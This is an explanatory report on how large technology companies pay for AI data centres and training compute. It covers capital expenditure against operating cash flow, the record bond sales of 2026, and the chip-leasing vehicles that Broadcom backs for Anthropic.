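Hyperscalers count finance leases differently in their headline capital expenditure. Microsoft includes the full value of new leases. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) shows that Meta includes only its repayments of principal, the part of each payment that reduces the amount owed. If each company leased $10 billion of servers for five years, Microsoft's figure would rise by $10 billion at once and Meta's by about $2 billion a year, while a measure of cash purchases alone would not rise.

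Many data-centre leases are closer to ordinary rent, and their payments reduce operating cash flow as they fall due. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, estimated that the five hyperscalers had about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that do not yet appear as debts on their balance sheets. Alphabet's share is still growing. By the end of September it had signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet also rents capacity from other cloud companies because it does not have enough of its own, and that cost is not counted as capital expenditure.

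The figure also includes much spending unrelated to training. Amazon's expected spending of $220 billion in 2026 covers warehouses, and D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that it also includes robots and satellites. Poleg warns in *Hyperscaler capex as a share of operating cash flow* that his ratio covers everything the companies buy and is not a measure of AI spending.

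FactSet expects processors and servers to account for about $380 billion of the five companies' capital expenditure in 2026, or around 60%, up from 43% in 2022. Part of the increase comes from higher memory chip prices rather than more computing. The same servers also handle all the companies' other cloud and AI work, so only part of the $380 billion pays for their own training, and the companies do not publish how much.

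### When spending overtook cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the combined capital expenditure of five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It took quarterly figures for the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 from the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and fitted a constant growth rate to each total. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%.

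At those rates, capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow grows by a factor of about 1.38 a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). A group of companies that spends half its operating cash flow on capital expenditure would therefore run out of free cash flow in a little over two years, and a group that spends 90% would run out in about four months.

Epoch AI excluded new finance leases because it wanted to compare cash coming in with cash going out. Starting the cash-flow trend at different dates between early 2022 and mid-2023 put the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns, such as Amazon collecting a lot of its cash around Christmas, delayed it by about a quarter. The projection simply extended past trends and did not model how much extra cash the new data centres would earn.

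The latest results are below. Meta's operating cash flow is calculated from its free cash flow and the capital expenditure in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Amazon's figures come from Amazon (2026), and its capital expenditure is net of proceeds from asset sales and incentives. Oracle's figures come from The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), and Microsoft's come from *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese news service Cailian Press.

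| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Q3 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Microsoft | Q3 2026 | — | $45.2 billion, including finance leases | Positive |
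| Oracle | Financial year to May 2026 | — | 174% of operating cash flow | Negative |

Epoch AI's trends implied that Alphabet would start spending more cash than it generates around the first quarter of 2027, and Meta around the third. Alphabet reached that point three quarters early, and Meta about a year early. Meta's revenue grew 26% from a year before, but Meta (2026) reported that its costs grew 68%. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes some of the pressure to billions of dollars in legal settlements. Microsoft, which Epoch AI expected to reach that point last, in 2028, is the only one of the five companies still clearly generating more cash than it spends.

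The date when the whole group's combined free cash flow turned negative is less certain. A market commentary published by Advisor Perspectives, a website for financial advisers, puts it in the second quarter of 2026, one quarter before Epoch AI's central estimate. The companies' results are consistent with that date but don't confirm it. Alphabet already had a deficit of $5.9 billion in that quarter, and Oracle had been negative for some time. Amazon's free cash flow over the twelve months to March was $1.2 billion, according to its first-quarter results, but the twelve-month figure was deeply negative by September. The group turned negative in the second quarter only if Microsoft's and Meta's surpluses were smaller than the other three companies' deficits. Both quarters are within Epoch AI's range.

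Free cash flow also depends on the period measured. Alphabet's was still $19.7 billion over the twelve months to September, because that total includes two strong quarters before the deficits began. Twelve-month figures remove seasonal effects but are slow to show a change of direction.

### Spending plans for 2027

The gap will probably widen. According to Reuters figures that The Next Web reported in July, the five companies' capital expenditure will be about $534 billion higher in 2027 than in 2025, while their operating cash flow will be only about $340 billion higher, or $1.57 of extra spending for each extra dollar of operating cash flow.

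Alphabet has said that its capital expenditure will rise again in 2027 and that it will give details with its fourth-quarter results. Gerut reports an expected $300 billion but doesn't say whether the figure comes from Alphabet, so it is safer to treat it as a forecast. That would be about $100 billion more than in 2026, similar to the increase in 2026. If Alphabet spends that much and its operating cash flow grows by 13% to 23% a year, it would need roughly $70 billion to $90 billion from other sources in 2027. The lower growth rate is Alphabet's own over the first nine months of 2026, and the higher is Epoch AI's rate for the group.

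Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and about $170 billion over the year, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (2026) from Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Yicai gives the year as 2026, but Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so the $170 billion may be for the year to June 2027. In that case, spending would fall from about $95 billion in the second half of 2026 to about $75 billion in the following six months, a marked change of direction in this industry.

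Amazon expects its cloud sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which it could hardly achieve without many more data centres. Morgan Stanley forecast in September that cloud companies worldwide would spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to a Yicai headline. In July, FactSet's figures showed spending by the five hyperscalers passing $900 billion only by their 2028 financial years. Analysts have repeatedly raised such estimates as the companies increased their spending plans, so forecasts even a few months old have tended to be too low.

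### How a company pays once free cash flow is gone

A company can start by spending its reserves, which requires nobody's agreement but works only until they run out. A company with $100 billion in the bank and a shortfall of $10 billion a quarter can continue for two and a half years, or less if the shortfall grows.

A company can also stop buying back its own shares from investors. Free cash flow doesn't include buybacks, so cutting them doesn't improve that figure, but it leaves more cash for data centres. This source is almost used up, since the largest hyperscalers' spending on buybacks fell from $50 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Advisor Perspectives commentary. Microsoft still has some room, since it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks in the third quarter of 2026, according to its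 *FY27 Q1* results.

Companies can also raise cash by selling new shares, the reverse of a buyback. Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale in June 2026 and increased it to $84.75 billion a day later. FactSet calls it the largest such transaction by a listed company. Only $44.75 billion, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as building data centres. This $44.75 billion was less than Alphabet's capital expenditure for the following quarter.

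The other $40 billion is an at-the-market programme, through which Alphabet can sell shares gradually at market prices. It will use most of that money to pay the tax that employees owe when they receive shares as pay. Alphabet would otherwise have used its own cash for this, so the programme frees money for AI, but slowly and indirectly. Counting the whole $84.75 billion as AI money that arrived in June would therefore overstate the sale.

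The companies fill much of the remaining gap by borrowing, mostly through bonds. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, and it bought back no shares. The sales brought in more than four times the quarter's shortfall, so Alphabet was also raising money for later spending.

A company can always build less, but not quickly. Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments over several years, covering chips, servers, electricity and video rights. According to FactSet, as chips take a larger share of capital expenditure, more of the spending goes on replacing equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete, and this spending is harder to stop than the construction of new buildings. Microsoft may be an early example. A year ago, half of its capital expenditure went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and now about three-quarters does.

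A company with spare computing capacity can rent it out. Press reports in July said that Meta was planning a cloud business to do this, although Meta had not confirmed the plan. The rent would improve Meta's cash flow, but its researchers could not use the chips while they were rented out.

### Why a company with negative free cash flow can keep training

A company can have negative free cash flow without being insolvent, which means being unable to pay its debts as they fall due or owing more than it owns. Alphabet's assets were worth $1,003 billion at the end of September, up from $595 billion nine months earlier, and it had no difficulty raising money.

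Profit stays positive because most of the cost of new equipment is deducted in later years. If a company buys $50 billion of chips that last five years, its cash falls by $50 billion now, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, while its depreciation was $8.4 billion, up 49% from a year earlier. The large profits of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether the new data centres will earn back their cost.

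Those profits also depend on how long chips remain useful. Hyperscalers assume five or six years. Some investors, such as Michael Burry, argue that three or four is more realistic, which would make the yearly depreciation charges much larger. The evidence so far supports the companies' assumption, since FactSet finds that rents and second-hand prices have held up well even for chips launched three to six years ago. But computing capacity is scarce now, and these chips could lose their value quickly if the shortage ended.

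Negative free cash flow can be dangerous if it lasts for years and the expected revenue never comes. Oracle is closer to this danger than the others because it already has much more debt relative to its earnings. For Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the more immediate effect is that their plans now depend partly on outside investors.

Even so, those investors do not have to approve a particular training run. A lender who finances one data centre expects repayment from that site's rent, so examines the tenant and the contract before lending. Someone who buys Alphabet's shares or ordinary bonds relies on the whole company, including its search advertising, YouTube and cloud business. Alphabet's managers can then spend the money on a model that may never earn anything. The $3 billion run in the earlier example would cost about 7% of Alphabet's operating cash flow for one quarter, and its failure would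 not threaten the company.

Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, and it used that income to develop Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. When analysts asked in April about the return on Meta's AI spending, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a very technical question". A bank would have required a better answer before lending a company the money to train the same model.

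Demand for chips elsewhere in the same company may be the stronger limit on internal training. Google Cloud had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter and kept 36% of it as operating profit, so Alphabet could have rented the chips that Google DeepMind trains on to customers at a good price. Customers have also reserved capacity far ahead. Alphabet had signed contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue by the end of September, and Microsoft for $677 billion from its business customers. Much of the new capacity will have to serve those contracts before either company's own researchers can use it.

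## Bonds sold by the large technology companies

The five hyperscalers have sold about $300 billion of bonds in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2025. The money covers much of the gap between their spending and their operating cash flow.

### A loan to the whole company

A corporate bond is a loan that a company splits into small pieces and sells to many lenders. Each piece has a face value, a yearly interest rate and a repayment date. Someone who bought $1,000 of the 30-year bonds that Microsoft sold in October 2026 will receive $62.50 a year until 2056, and then the $1,000. The buyer can sell the bond to another investor at any time. Microsoft receives no money from that sale and owes the same payments to the new holder.

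Hyperscalers call most of their bonds "senior notes". "Senior" means that if the company goes bankrupt, the holders have a claim ahead of any junior lenders and the shareholders. The notes have no collateral, so holders depend on the whole company's income.

The main buyers of these bonds are insurers, pension funds and investment funds. Insurers and pension funds like long-term bonds because they must make payments decades from now. To sell a bond, a company hires banks, which suggest an interest rate, collect orders and usually lower the rate if orders far exceed the amount on offer. A well-known company can raise $25 billion this way in a day.

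Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade companies by how likely they are to default. S&P's top grade is AAA, and its grades down to BBB− count as investment grade. Many insurers and funds can buy few or no bonds rated below investment grade, so a company's rating affects both how many lenders it can approach and how much interest it pays. Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only listed American companies with the top grade from both Moody's and S&P, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. S&P rates Meta AA−. It rates Oracle BBB−, the lowest investment grade, while Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle one step higher, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026), a Chinese report on Oracle's prospectus.

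The interest on these bonds is small compared with what the larger companies earn. Meta's two sales in November will cost it roughly $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion a year in interest, a little over 1% of its operating cash flow at the third quarter's pace. Meta could pay that from its advertising business even if all its future models failed.

Lenders still depend on demand for AI in general. When Moody's confirmed Microsoft's top rating in August, it cited the company's relationship with OpenAI and forecast revenue growth of 18% to 19% a year, driven by the cloud business. Oracle's lenders depend much more on AI demand, because Oracle has no advertising business of Meta's size and its capital expenditure far exceeds its operating cash flow.

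A company can use the money it raises from bonds for almost anything. Microsoft's October bonds are for general corporate purposes, including capital expenditure. Oracle's prospectus also allows debt repayment, acquisitions, dividends and share buybacks. A pension fund that would never lend to OpenAI may therefore be helping to pay for the cluster OpenAI trains on. But because the money can also go to other uses, bond totals don't measure AI spending. Microsoft, for example, has to repay $4 billion of older notes in February.

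### How much the companies have sold

*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) gives the amount of bonds each company sold. Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at the investment company Invesco, writes that Microsoft has sold no bonds this year, but Microsoft had sold $25 billion of bonds a month earlier. Brill's figures also leave out the November sales. The table adds the Microsoft and November sales, along with Alphabet's sale of 6 billion Canadian dollars (US$4.2 billion) on November 20, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). Amounts in other currencies are approximate.

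| Bonds sold in 2026 | In US dollars | In other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | $36 billion | $99 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | $47 billion | $92 billion |
| Meta | $40 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Oracle | $35 billion | — | $35 billion |
| Microsoft | $25 billion | — | $25 billion |
| All five | $208 billion | $93 billion | $301 billion |

Without the November sales, the table's dollar column totals $183 billion. This is close to a separate count in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026), which puts the five companies' sales in the American market at $182.0 billion by October 30.

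Borrowing on this scale is new for these companies. The investment company Vanguard estimates that they sold $93.3 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with $17 billion to $50 billion a year from 2020 to 2024 (Chief Investment Officer, *How AI-Related Debt is Changing the Bond Market*). *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) gives $109 billion for 2025, probably because it includes other currencies. About $90 billion of that was sold in the last four months of the year.

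The $301 billion would pay the upfront cost of seven one-gigawatt sites at $40 billion each. It also equals almost 40% of the $777 billion that analysts expected the five companies to invest in 2026, according to the Vanguard figures. Some of the bond money repays old debt and some is for later years, so the bonds may have paid for a smaller share of that investment.

The US Federal Reserve's figures, published in November, are much larger because they cover more kinds of borrowing. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to the Fed figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Yicai reports that investment-grade technology companies issued most of this debt, but that AI borrowing now also includes private loans,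 structured credit and loans for single projects. The $680 billion includes the five hyperscalers' bonds, which make up a little over a third of it, so adding the two figures would count those bonds twice.

Estimates of AI's share of the bond market also differ. The Federal Reserve puts borrowing tied to advanced computing at about 31% of this year's investment-grade bond sales by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. Vanguard's figure for the first seven months of 2026 is lower, at 11%, because Vanguard counts only the five hyperscalers and compares them with all investment-grade borrowers, including banks. The Federal Reserve's figure better measures how dependent the market has become on AI, while Vanguard's is closer to the share raised by the largest owners of training clusters.

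### Five sales in a week

Between October 29 and November 4, 2026, four of the five hyperscalers sold about $67 billion of bonds. Microsoft's terms below come from Atkins. The terms of Meta's dollar bonds and Oracle's bonds come from two Chinese press reports of the companies' filings by 东方财富网, *Meta将通过五期美元债券发行募资150亿美元* (2026) and *甲骨文完成100亿美元票据定价* (2026). Kitson's *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (2026) covers Alphabet's sale, and Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026) covers Meta's euro sale.

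| Company and date | Amount | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 29 | $25 billion in ten parts | 5.20% for five years, 5.55% for ten, 6.25% for thirty |
| Alphabet, November 2 | €6 billion in seven parts | — |
| Oracle, November 2 | $10 billion | 7.000% to 8.650%, due 2029 to 2046 |
| Meta, November 3 | $15 billion in five parts | Includes 5.85% due 2031 and 6.25% due 2033 |
| Meta, November 4 | €9 billion in six parts | 4.3% to 6.4%, the last due 2065 |

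Meta paid 0.65 percentage points more than Microsoft to borrow dollars for five years, and 1.65 points more than it had paid a year earlier. Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) shows a rate of 4.200% on the five-year part of a $30 billion bond sale in October 2025. Meta's rate has risen since then partly because government borrowing costs rose and partly because its own spread over government bonds widened.

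These differences have a modest effect on the cost of training. If Microsoft borrowed $40 billion for a one-gigawatt site at its 30-year rate of 6.25%, it would pay $2.5 billion a year in interest. Oracle, at its highest rate of 8.65%, would pay almost $3.5 billion, even though its loan would be ten years shorter. A training run that filled the site for four months would account for about $320 million of the difference, roughly a tenth of the run's $3 billion cost. A shortage of willing lenders could matter more, because it could prevent a company from building the site at all.

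Investor demand was strong in November. Orders for Meta's dollar bonds peaked at $58 billion, 3.9 times the amount on offer, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). Its euro sale drew €53 billion of orders, well above the previous European record of €31 billion, which the brewer AB InBev set in 2016. Alphabet's €6 billion sale drew just over €17 billion. 정 (2026), in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*, a Korean news report, explains that Meta offered a larger spread than Alphabet.

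Orders are a poor measure of how much a company could have borrowed. Investors often ask for more bonds than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, and they can withdraw when the banks lower the rate. In April Meta had $96 billion of orders for a $25 billion sale, or 3.8 times the amount on offer. The ratio was almost the same in November, but Meta had to offer a higher rate then to reach it.

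Besides bonds, Oracle sold 86.2 million new shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price, and expected to receive about $9.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). At the closing price, the shares would have brought in almost $1.3 billion more. Oracle probably accepted the discount because raising all $20 billion through bonds would have put its investment-grade rating at greater risk.

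### What could limit further borrowing

American companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, 29.8% more than in the same months of 2025, according to figures from the trade body SIFMA that Brill cites. The five hyperscalers account for only about a quarter to a third of that roughly $440 billion increase. Other companies also borrowed more, so the hyperscalers have not crowded them out of the market, although they may have made borrowing more expensive for them.

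The amount of debt investors already hold matters as much as a year's sales. Eufinger and Sakasai put AI-related debt at about 15% of the American investment-grade market. The Federal Reserve estimates that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion. If the two estimates cover roughly the same debt, the whole investment-grade market is worth about $7 trillion. At that size, another year of dollar bond sales like 2026's would add almost three percentage points to the five hyperscalers' share, which Eufinger and Sakasai expected to be about 5% by the end of this year.

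This could become a problem because most bond investors limit how much they lend to one company. An insurer with $50 billion of corporate bonds and a 2% limit can own at most $1 billion of Meta's bonds. Once it reaches that limit, it will not buy more even at a higher interest rate. Investors set different limits and rarely publish them, so nobody can work out exactly how much more they could buy. At 5% of the market, the five companies average 1% each, so a fund that holds the whole market would be well within a 2% limit. At 8% they would average 1.6%, and the largest borrowers could exceed the limit.

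Funds that copy a bond market index buy each company's bonds roughly in proportion to the amount outstanding, so they have to buy more of Amazon's bonds as Amazon borrows more. This creates some automatic demand, but only as long as savers keep putting money into the funds.

Borrowing abroad also helps, because it reaches investors who buy few dollar bonds. Alphabet has done this most. It had sold $35.8 billion of bonds in foreign currencies before November, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). In November it added the euro and Canadian sales and its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, at yields of 2.5% to 5.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). But these markets are smaller than the American one, and the Canadian sale raised less than a tenth of Alphabet's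 third-quarter capital expenditure.

Ratings are an immediate constraint only for Oracle. Because AI spending could weaken Meta's cash flow, S&P recently changed its outlook for the company from stable to negative, which means it may lower the rating. A one-step cut would take Meta to A+, still six steps above junk (below investment grade). The same cut would take Oracle to junk at S&P. That would probably raise Oracle's borrowing costs at once, though it might not force every investor to sell, since some major bond indices use the middle of the three agencies' ratings and Oracle's other two are a step higher.

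A high credit rating does not guarantee a low interest rate. The banks first offered Microsoft's 40-year bonds at a yield about 1.35 percentage points above that of government bonds. This gap was similar to those for Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower ratings. Investors may have wanted extra interest because they already held a lot of technology debt or expected companies to issue much more.

The hyperscalers are also competing with other large borrowers. SpaceX, Nvidia and the software company Salesforce have each sold $25 billion of bonds in a single sale this year, and the media company Skydance sold $30 billion of investment-grade bonds plus $12.4 billion of junk bonds. Ten of the 21 largest bond sales in history took place in 2026. Brill writes that Invesco is holding back some money because it expects better terms as competition increases. Investors who do the same can push up interest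 rates before the market runs short of money.

### The supply of long-dated debt

A large supply of long bonds can also raise interest rates for everybody. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper, makes this argument using duration, which measures how much a bond's price changes when interest rates change.

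If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the price of Microsoft's new 30-year bond falls by about 12%, while the price of a typical two-year bond falls by about 2%. A billion dollars of 30-year bonds therefore exposes investors to about six times as much interest-rate risk as the same amount of two-year bonds. Investors can take on only a limited amount of this risk, so when borrowers sell more long bonds, buyers want higher long-term rates, and governments and other companies have to pay more to borrow too.

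De Vere and colleagues identify three ways AI borrowing could add to the supply of duration. The most direct is that technology companies sell long bonds. Most of the hyperscalers' bonds last five years or more, and in February Alphabet sold a 100-year bond.

Private loans can also add to the supply of duration, even though they usually have floating rates. The interest on a floating-rate loan changes with market rates, so the loan's value hardly changes. But a data-centre developer with such a loan may prefer predictable payments and sign a swap, a contract in which it pays a bank a fixed rate and receives a floating rate in return. The bank then receives fixed payments for years, and so carries much the same interest-rate risk as the owner of a long bond.

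AI borrowers could also crowd out banks and other financial companies. This probably matters because banks often swap their fixed-rate debt into floating-rate debt, which puts them on the receiving side of swaps like the developer's. If banks sell fewer bonds, fewer of them will want to take that side, and other investors must take on the risk.

De Vere and colleagues cite as evidence a divergence between long-term interest rates and long-term swap spreads (fixed swap rates minus government bond yields). A rush of borrowers wanting to pay fixed rates could produce that pattern, but government borrowing and inflation also affect long-term rates, so the divergence does not show how much AI contributed. The three channels are still a good reason to watch long-term rates.

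Microsoft's borrowing costs depend heavily on government rates. In 2017 it sold ten-year notes at 3.3%, 0.85 percentage points above the government rate. Its new ten-year notes are only 0.65 points above the government rate, but they cost 5.55% because that rate has doubled from about 2.45% to 4.9%. Even with a perfect credit rating, Microsoft can do little about the government rate.

### Debt compared with earnings

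Brill argues that the hyperscalers can afford what they have borrowed. Since the end of 2024, their debt has grown by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by $323 billion. They therefore added $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA, which is low by the standards of most companies. Brill expects EBITDA to grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029.

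The comparison is fair but limited. EBITDA excludes both the cash spent on chips and the depreciation that follows, so at a company that buys huge numbers of chips, it can rise quickly while free cash flow is negative. The debt figure also excludes leases that have not started and guarantees to other companies, which the Federal Reserve counts separately.

The figures may be out of date as well. Brill's issuance totals leave out the sales between October 29 and November 4, and if the debt figure does too, the increase since 2024 is now about $430 billion before any repayments. That would be $1.34 of new debt for each new dollar of yearly EBITDA, which is still modest for the group as a whole. But a total for five companies is of little use for judging Oracle's debt, because Oracle's lenders cannot claim any of Microsoft's earnings.

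Invesco also has an interest in how investors see this debt. The portfolios it manages may hold the companies' bonds, which are worth more when investors are confident. But it would earn more on its next purchases if rates rose, so its interests do not all favour an optimistic view.

Central banks are more worried. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects the debt of the seven largest AI companies to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. When the Federal Reserve asked 23 banks, investment funds and other financial firms in September and October about the main risks to the financial system, 87% named AI, up from 50% in the spring. These answers are opinions and don't show that any company will default. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says in its foreword that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is for AI. If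 a cloud company invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on that company's cloud, the cloud company's earnings rise, and lenders may see those earnings as a reason to lend more.

The two views differ mainly over future earnings. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and to be positive again by 2029. Bond buyers have already supplied more than $200 billion in 2026, so the market could cover the worst year of this forecast. But analysts expect capital expenditure of $1.08 trillion in 2027, which, combined with Brill's forecast, implies operating cash flow of about $880 billion. If operating cash flow were 10% lower and the companies did not cut their spending, the shortfall would be $288 billion, almost 50% more than Brill forecasts.

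## Loans secured on chips, data centres and leases

In June 2026 lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy AI chips for Anthropic. The company had never sold a corporate bond. Some investors had to bid without seeing its accounts, according to 张's Chinese report on the deal, *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单*. They could do so because their borrower is a new company that owns the chips, not Anthropic itself, and the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of their losses if Anthropic stopped paying rent.

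### How a special purpose vehicle works

A special purpose vehicle is a company that exists to own one set of assets and owe the debt that paid for them. Suppose a lab wants $1 billion of chips but does not want to pay for them upfront. An investment firm sets up a vehicle and buys its shares for $50 million. The lab signs a five-year lease at $240 million a year. The vehicle uses that lease to borrow $950 million, then buys the chips and delivers them to the lab. If the interest rate is 6%, about $225 million of each year's rent goes to the lenders as interest and repayment, and the investment firm keeps the rest. After five years the vehicle has no debt, and the investment firm owns whatever the chips are still worth.

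Lenders like this arrangement because they only have to assess one lease and one set of chips. If the lab goes bankrupt, they also don't have to compete with its other creditors for the chips, since the lab never owned them. The investment firm likes it because the lenders can't normally claim its other assets if the vehicle fails.

Most vehicles have both senior and junior lenders, and the junior ones charge more because the vehicle repays them last. Suppose the vehicle in the example borrowed $850 million of senior and $100 million of junior debt, and the lab stops paying after a year. The vehicle then owes about $700 million to the senior lenders and $80 million to the junior ones. If it sells the chips for $720 million, the senior lenders recover everything, the junior lenders get $20 million and the investment firm gets nothing.

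A stronger company can reduce these losses with a backstop, a promise to cover some of them if the tenant stops paying. It can also give a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the owner if the asset is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. Neither promise costs the company cash at the start, but either could become expensive later.

### The $34.5 billion loan for Google's chips

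Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal that supplies Anthropic with chips through a financing vehicle called AI XPV Platform. The vehicle is buying more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom, and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. Funds run by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, together with Blackstone, another investment firm, and several banks. An Apollo business bought the vehicle's shares for $800 million, so the owner supplied only about 2% of the money.

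The debt has three layers. The information on buyers in the table comes from 张 and The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above government bonds | Yes | Banks |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Insurers and other large investors |
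| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | — |

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Counting the full $34.5 billion as 2026 spending would therefore greatly overstate that year's total. The stages also mean that the amount lent never greatly exceeds the value of the chips the vehicle could sell.

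Broadcom has to pay only if Anthropic defaults and the racks then sell for too little to repay the senior debt. If the vehicle owed $20 billion of senior debt and sold the racks for $14 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $6 billion and the junior lenders would get nothing. Broadcom could also take over the lease. In its quarterly report, Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, slightly below the $30 billion of supported debt, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of the early loans before the last racks arrive.

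Broadcom's potential loss depends mainly on the price of used chips. The next table assumes that the vehicle spends all its money on racks in a single day, that Anthropic makes equal yearly payments that include 6% interest, and that all layers shrink at the same pace. In the table, the chips lose 28% of their value a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues' method implies.

| Years after the start | Value of the chips | All debt | Debt that Broadcom supports |
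|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35.3 billion | $34.5 billion | $30.0 billion |
| 1 | $25.4 billion | $28.4 billion | $24.7 billion |
| 2 | $18.3 billion | $21.9 billion | $19.0 billion |
| 3 | $13.2 billion | $15.0 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 4 | $9.5 billion | $7.7 billion | $6.7 billion |

On these assumptions, the chips are worth about as much as the debt Broadcom supports throughout, so a default would cost Broadcom less than $1 billion. But if the racks sold for half the assumed price after one year, Broadcom would owe about $12 billion. Even at the assumed prices, the junior lenders would lose most of their money in a default during the first three years, which helps explain why they charge 8.5%.

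The same assumptions imply rent of at least $8.2 billion a year. A training run that used all these chips for four months would account for about $2.7 billion of that, and Anthropic owes the rent whether or not the run produces a useful model.

### What the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% measures

The A2 layer pays 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B layer, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support for A2, because the vehicle also repays A2 before B. Even without that support, lenders would have accepted less than B's 8.5% for being repaid first.

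The bound is inexact because the junior lenders paid only 98 to 99 cents for each dollar of debt, according to The Paypers. They collect interest and repayment on the full dollar, so they earn about 9% if the debt runs its full five years. That widens the gap to more than three percentage points.

A larger problem is that the 8.5% rate comes from a sale of only $4.5 billion. Nobody knows what rate Anthropic would have had to offer to raise the other $30 billion without Broadcom's support, or whether enough lenders would have agreed at any interest rate. If too few would have, the support was valuable mainly because it made the deal possible, and a difference in interest rates cannot measure that.

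Epoch AI takes the $4.5 billion as evidence that investors will rely on Anthropic directly, but that sum was only 13% of the chip loan, and investors charged more for it.

### A larger loan four months later

In October Broadcom arranged a second vehicle to buy chips for Anthropic, with $63 billion of financing. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says that deliveries should start in 2027 and that Broadcom is providing support equal to the senior debt. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion.

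The terms of the support differ from June's. According to 董 (2026), *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, a Chinese summary of American press reports, if the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the unpaid lease amount after a default, Broadcom must pay the shortfall. If Anthropic still owed $50 billion and the racks sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $6.25 billion. Broadcom considers a payment unlikely.

The deal nearly failed because some of the banks considered leaving in the weeks before the announcement. Interest rates had risen, and they thought they would be paid too little for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the last weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher rates and stronger protection against losses. The money was available, but on stricter terms than the banks had first accepted, and only with more help from the supplier.

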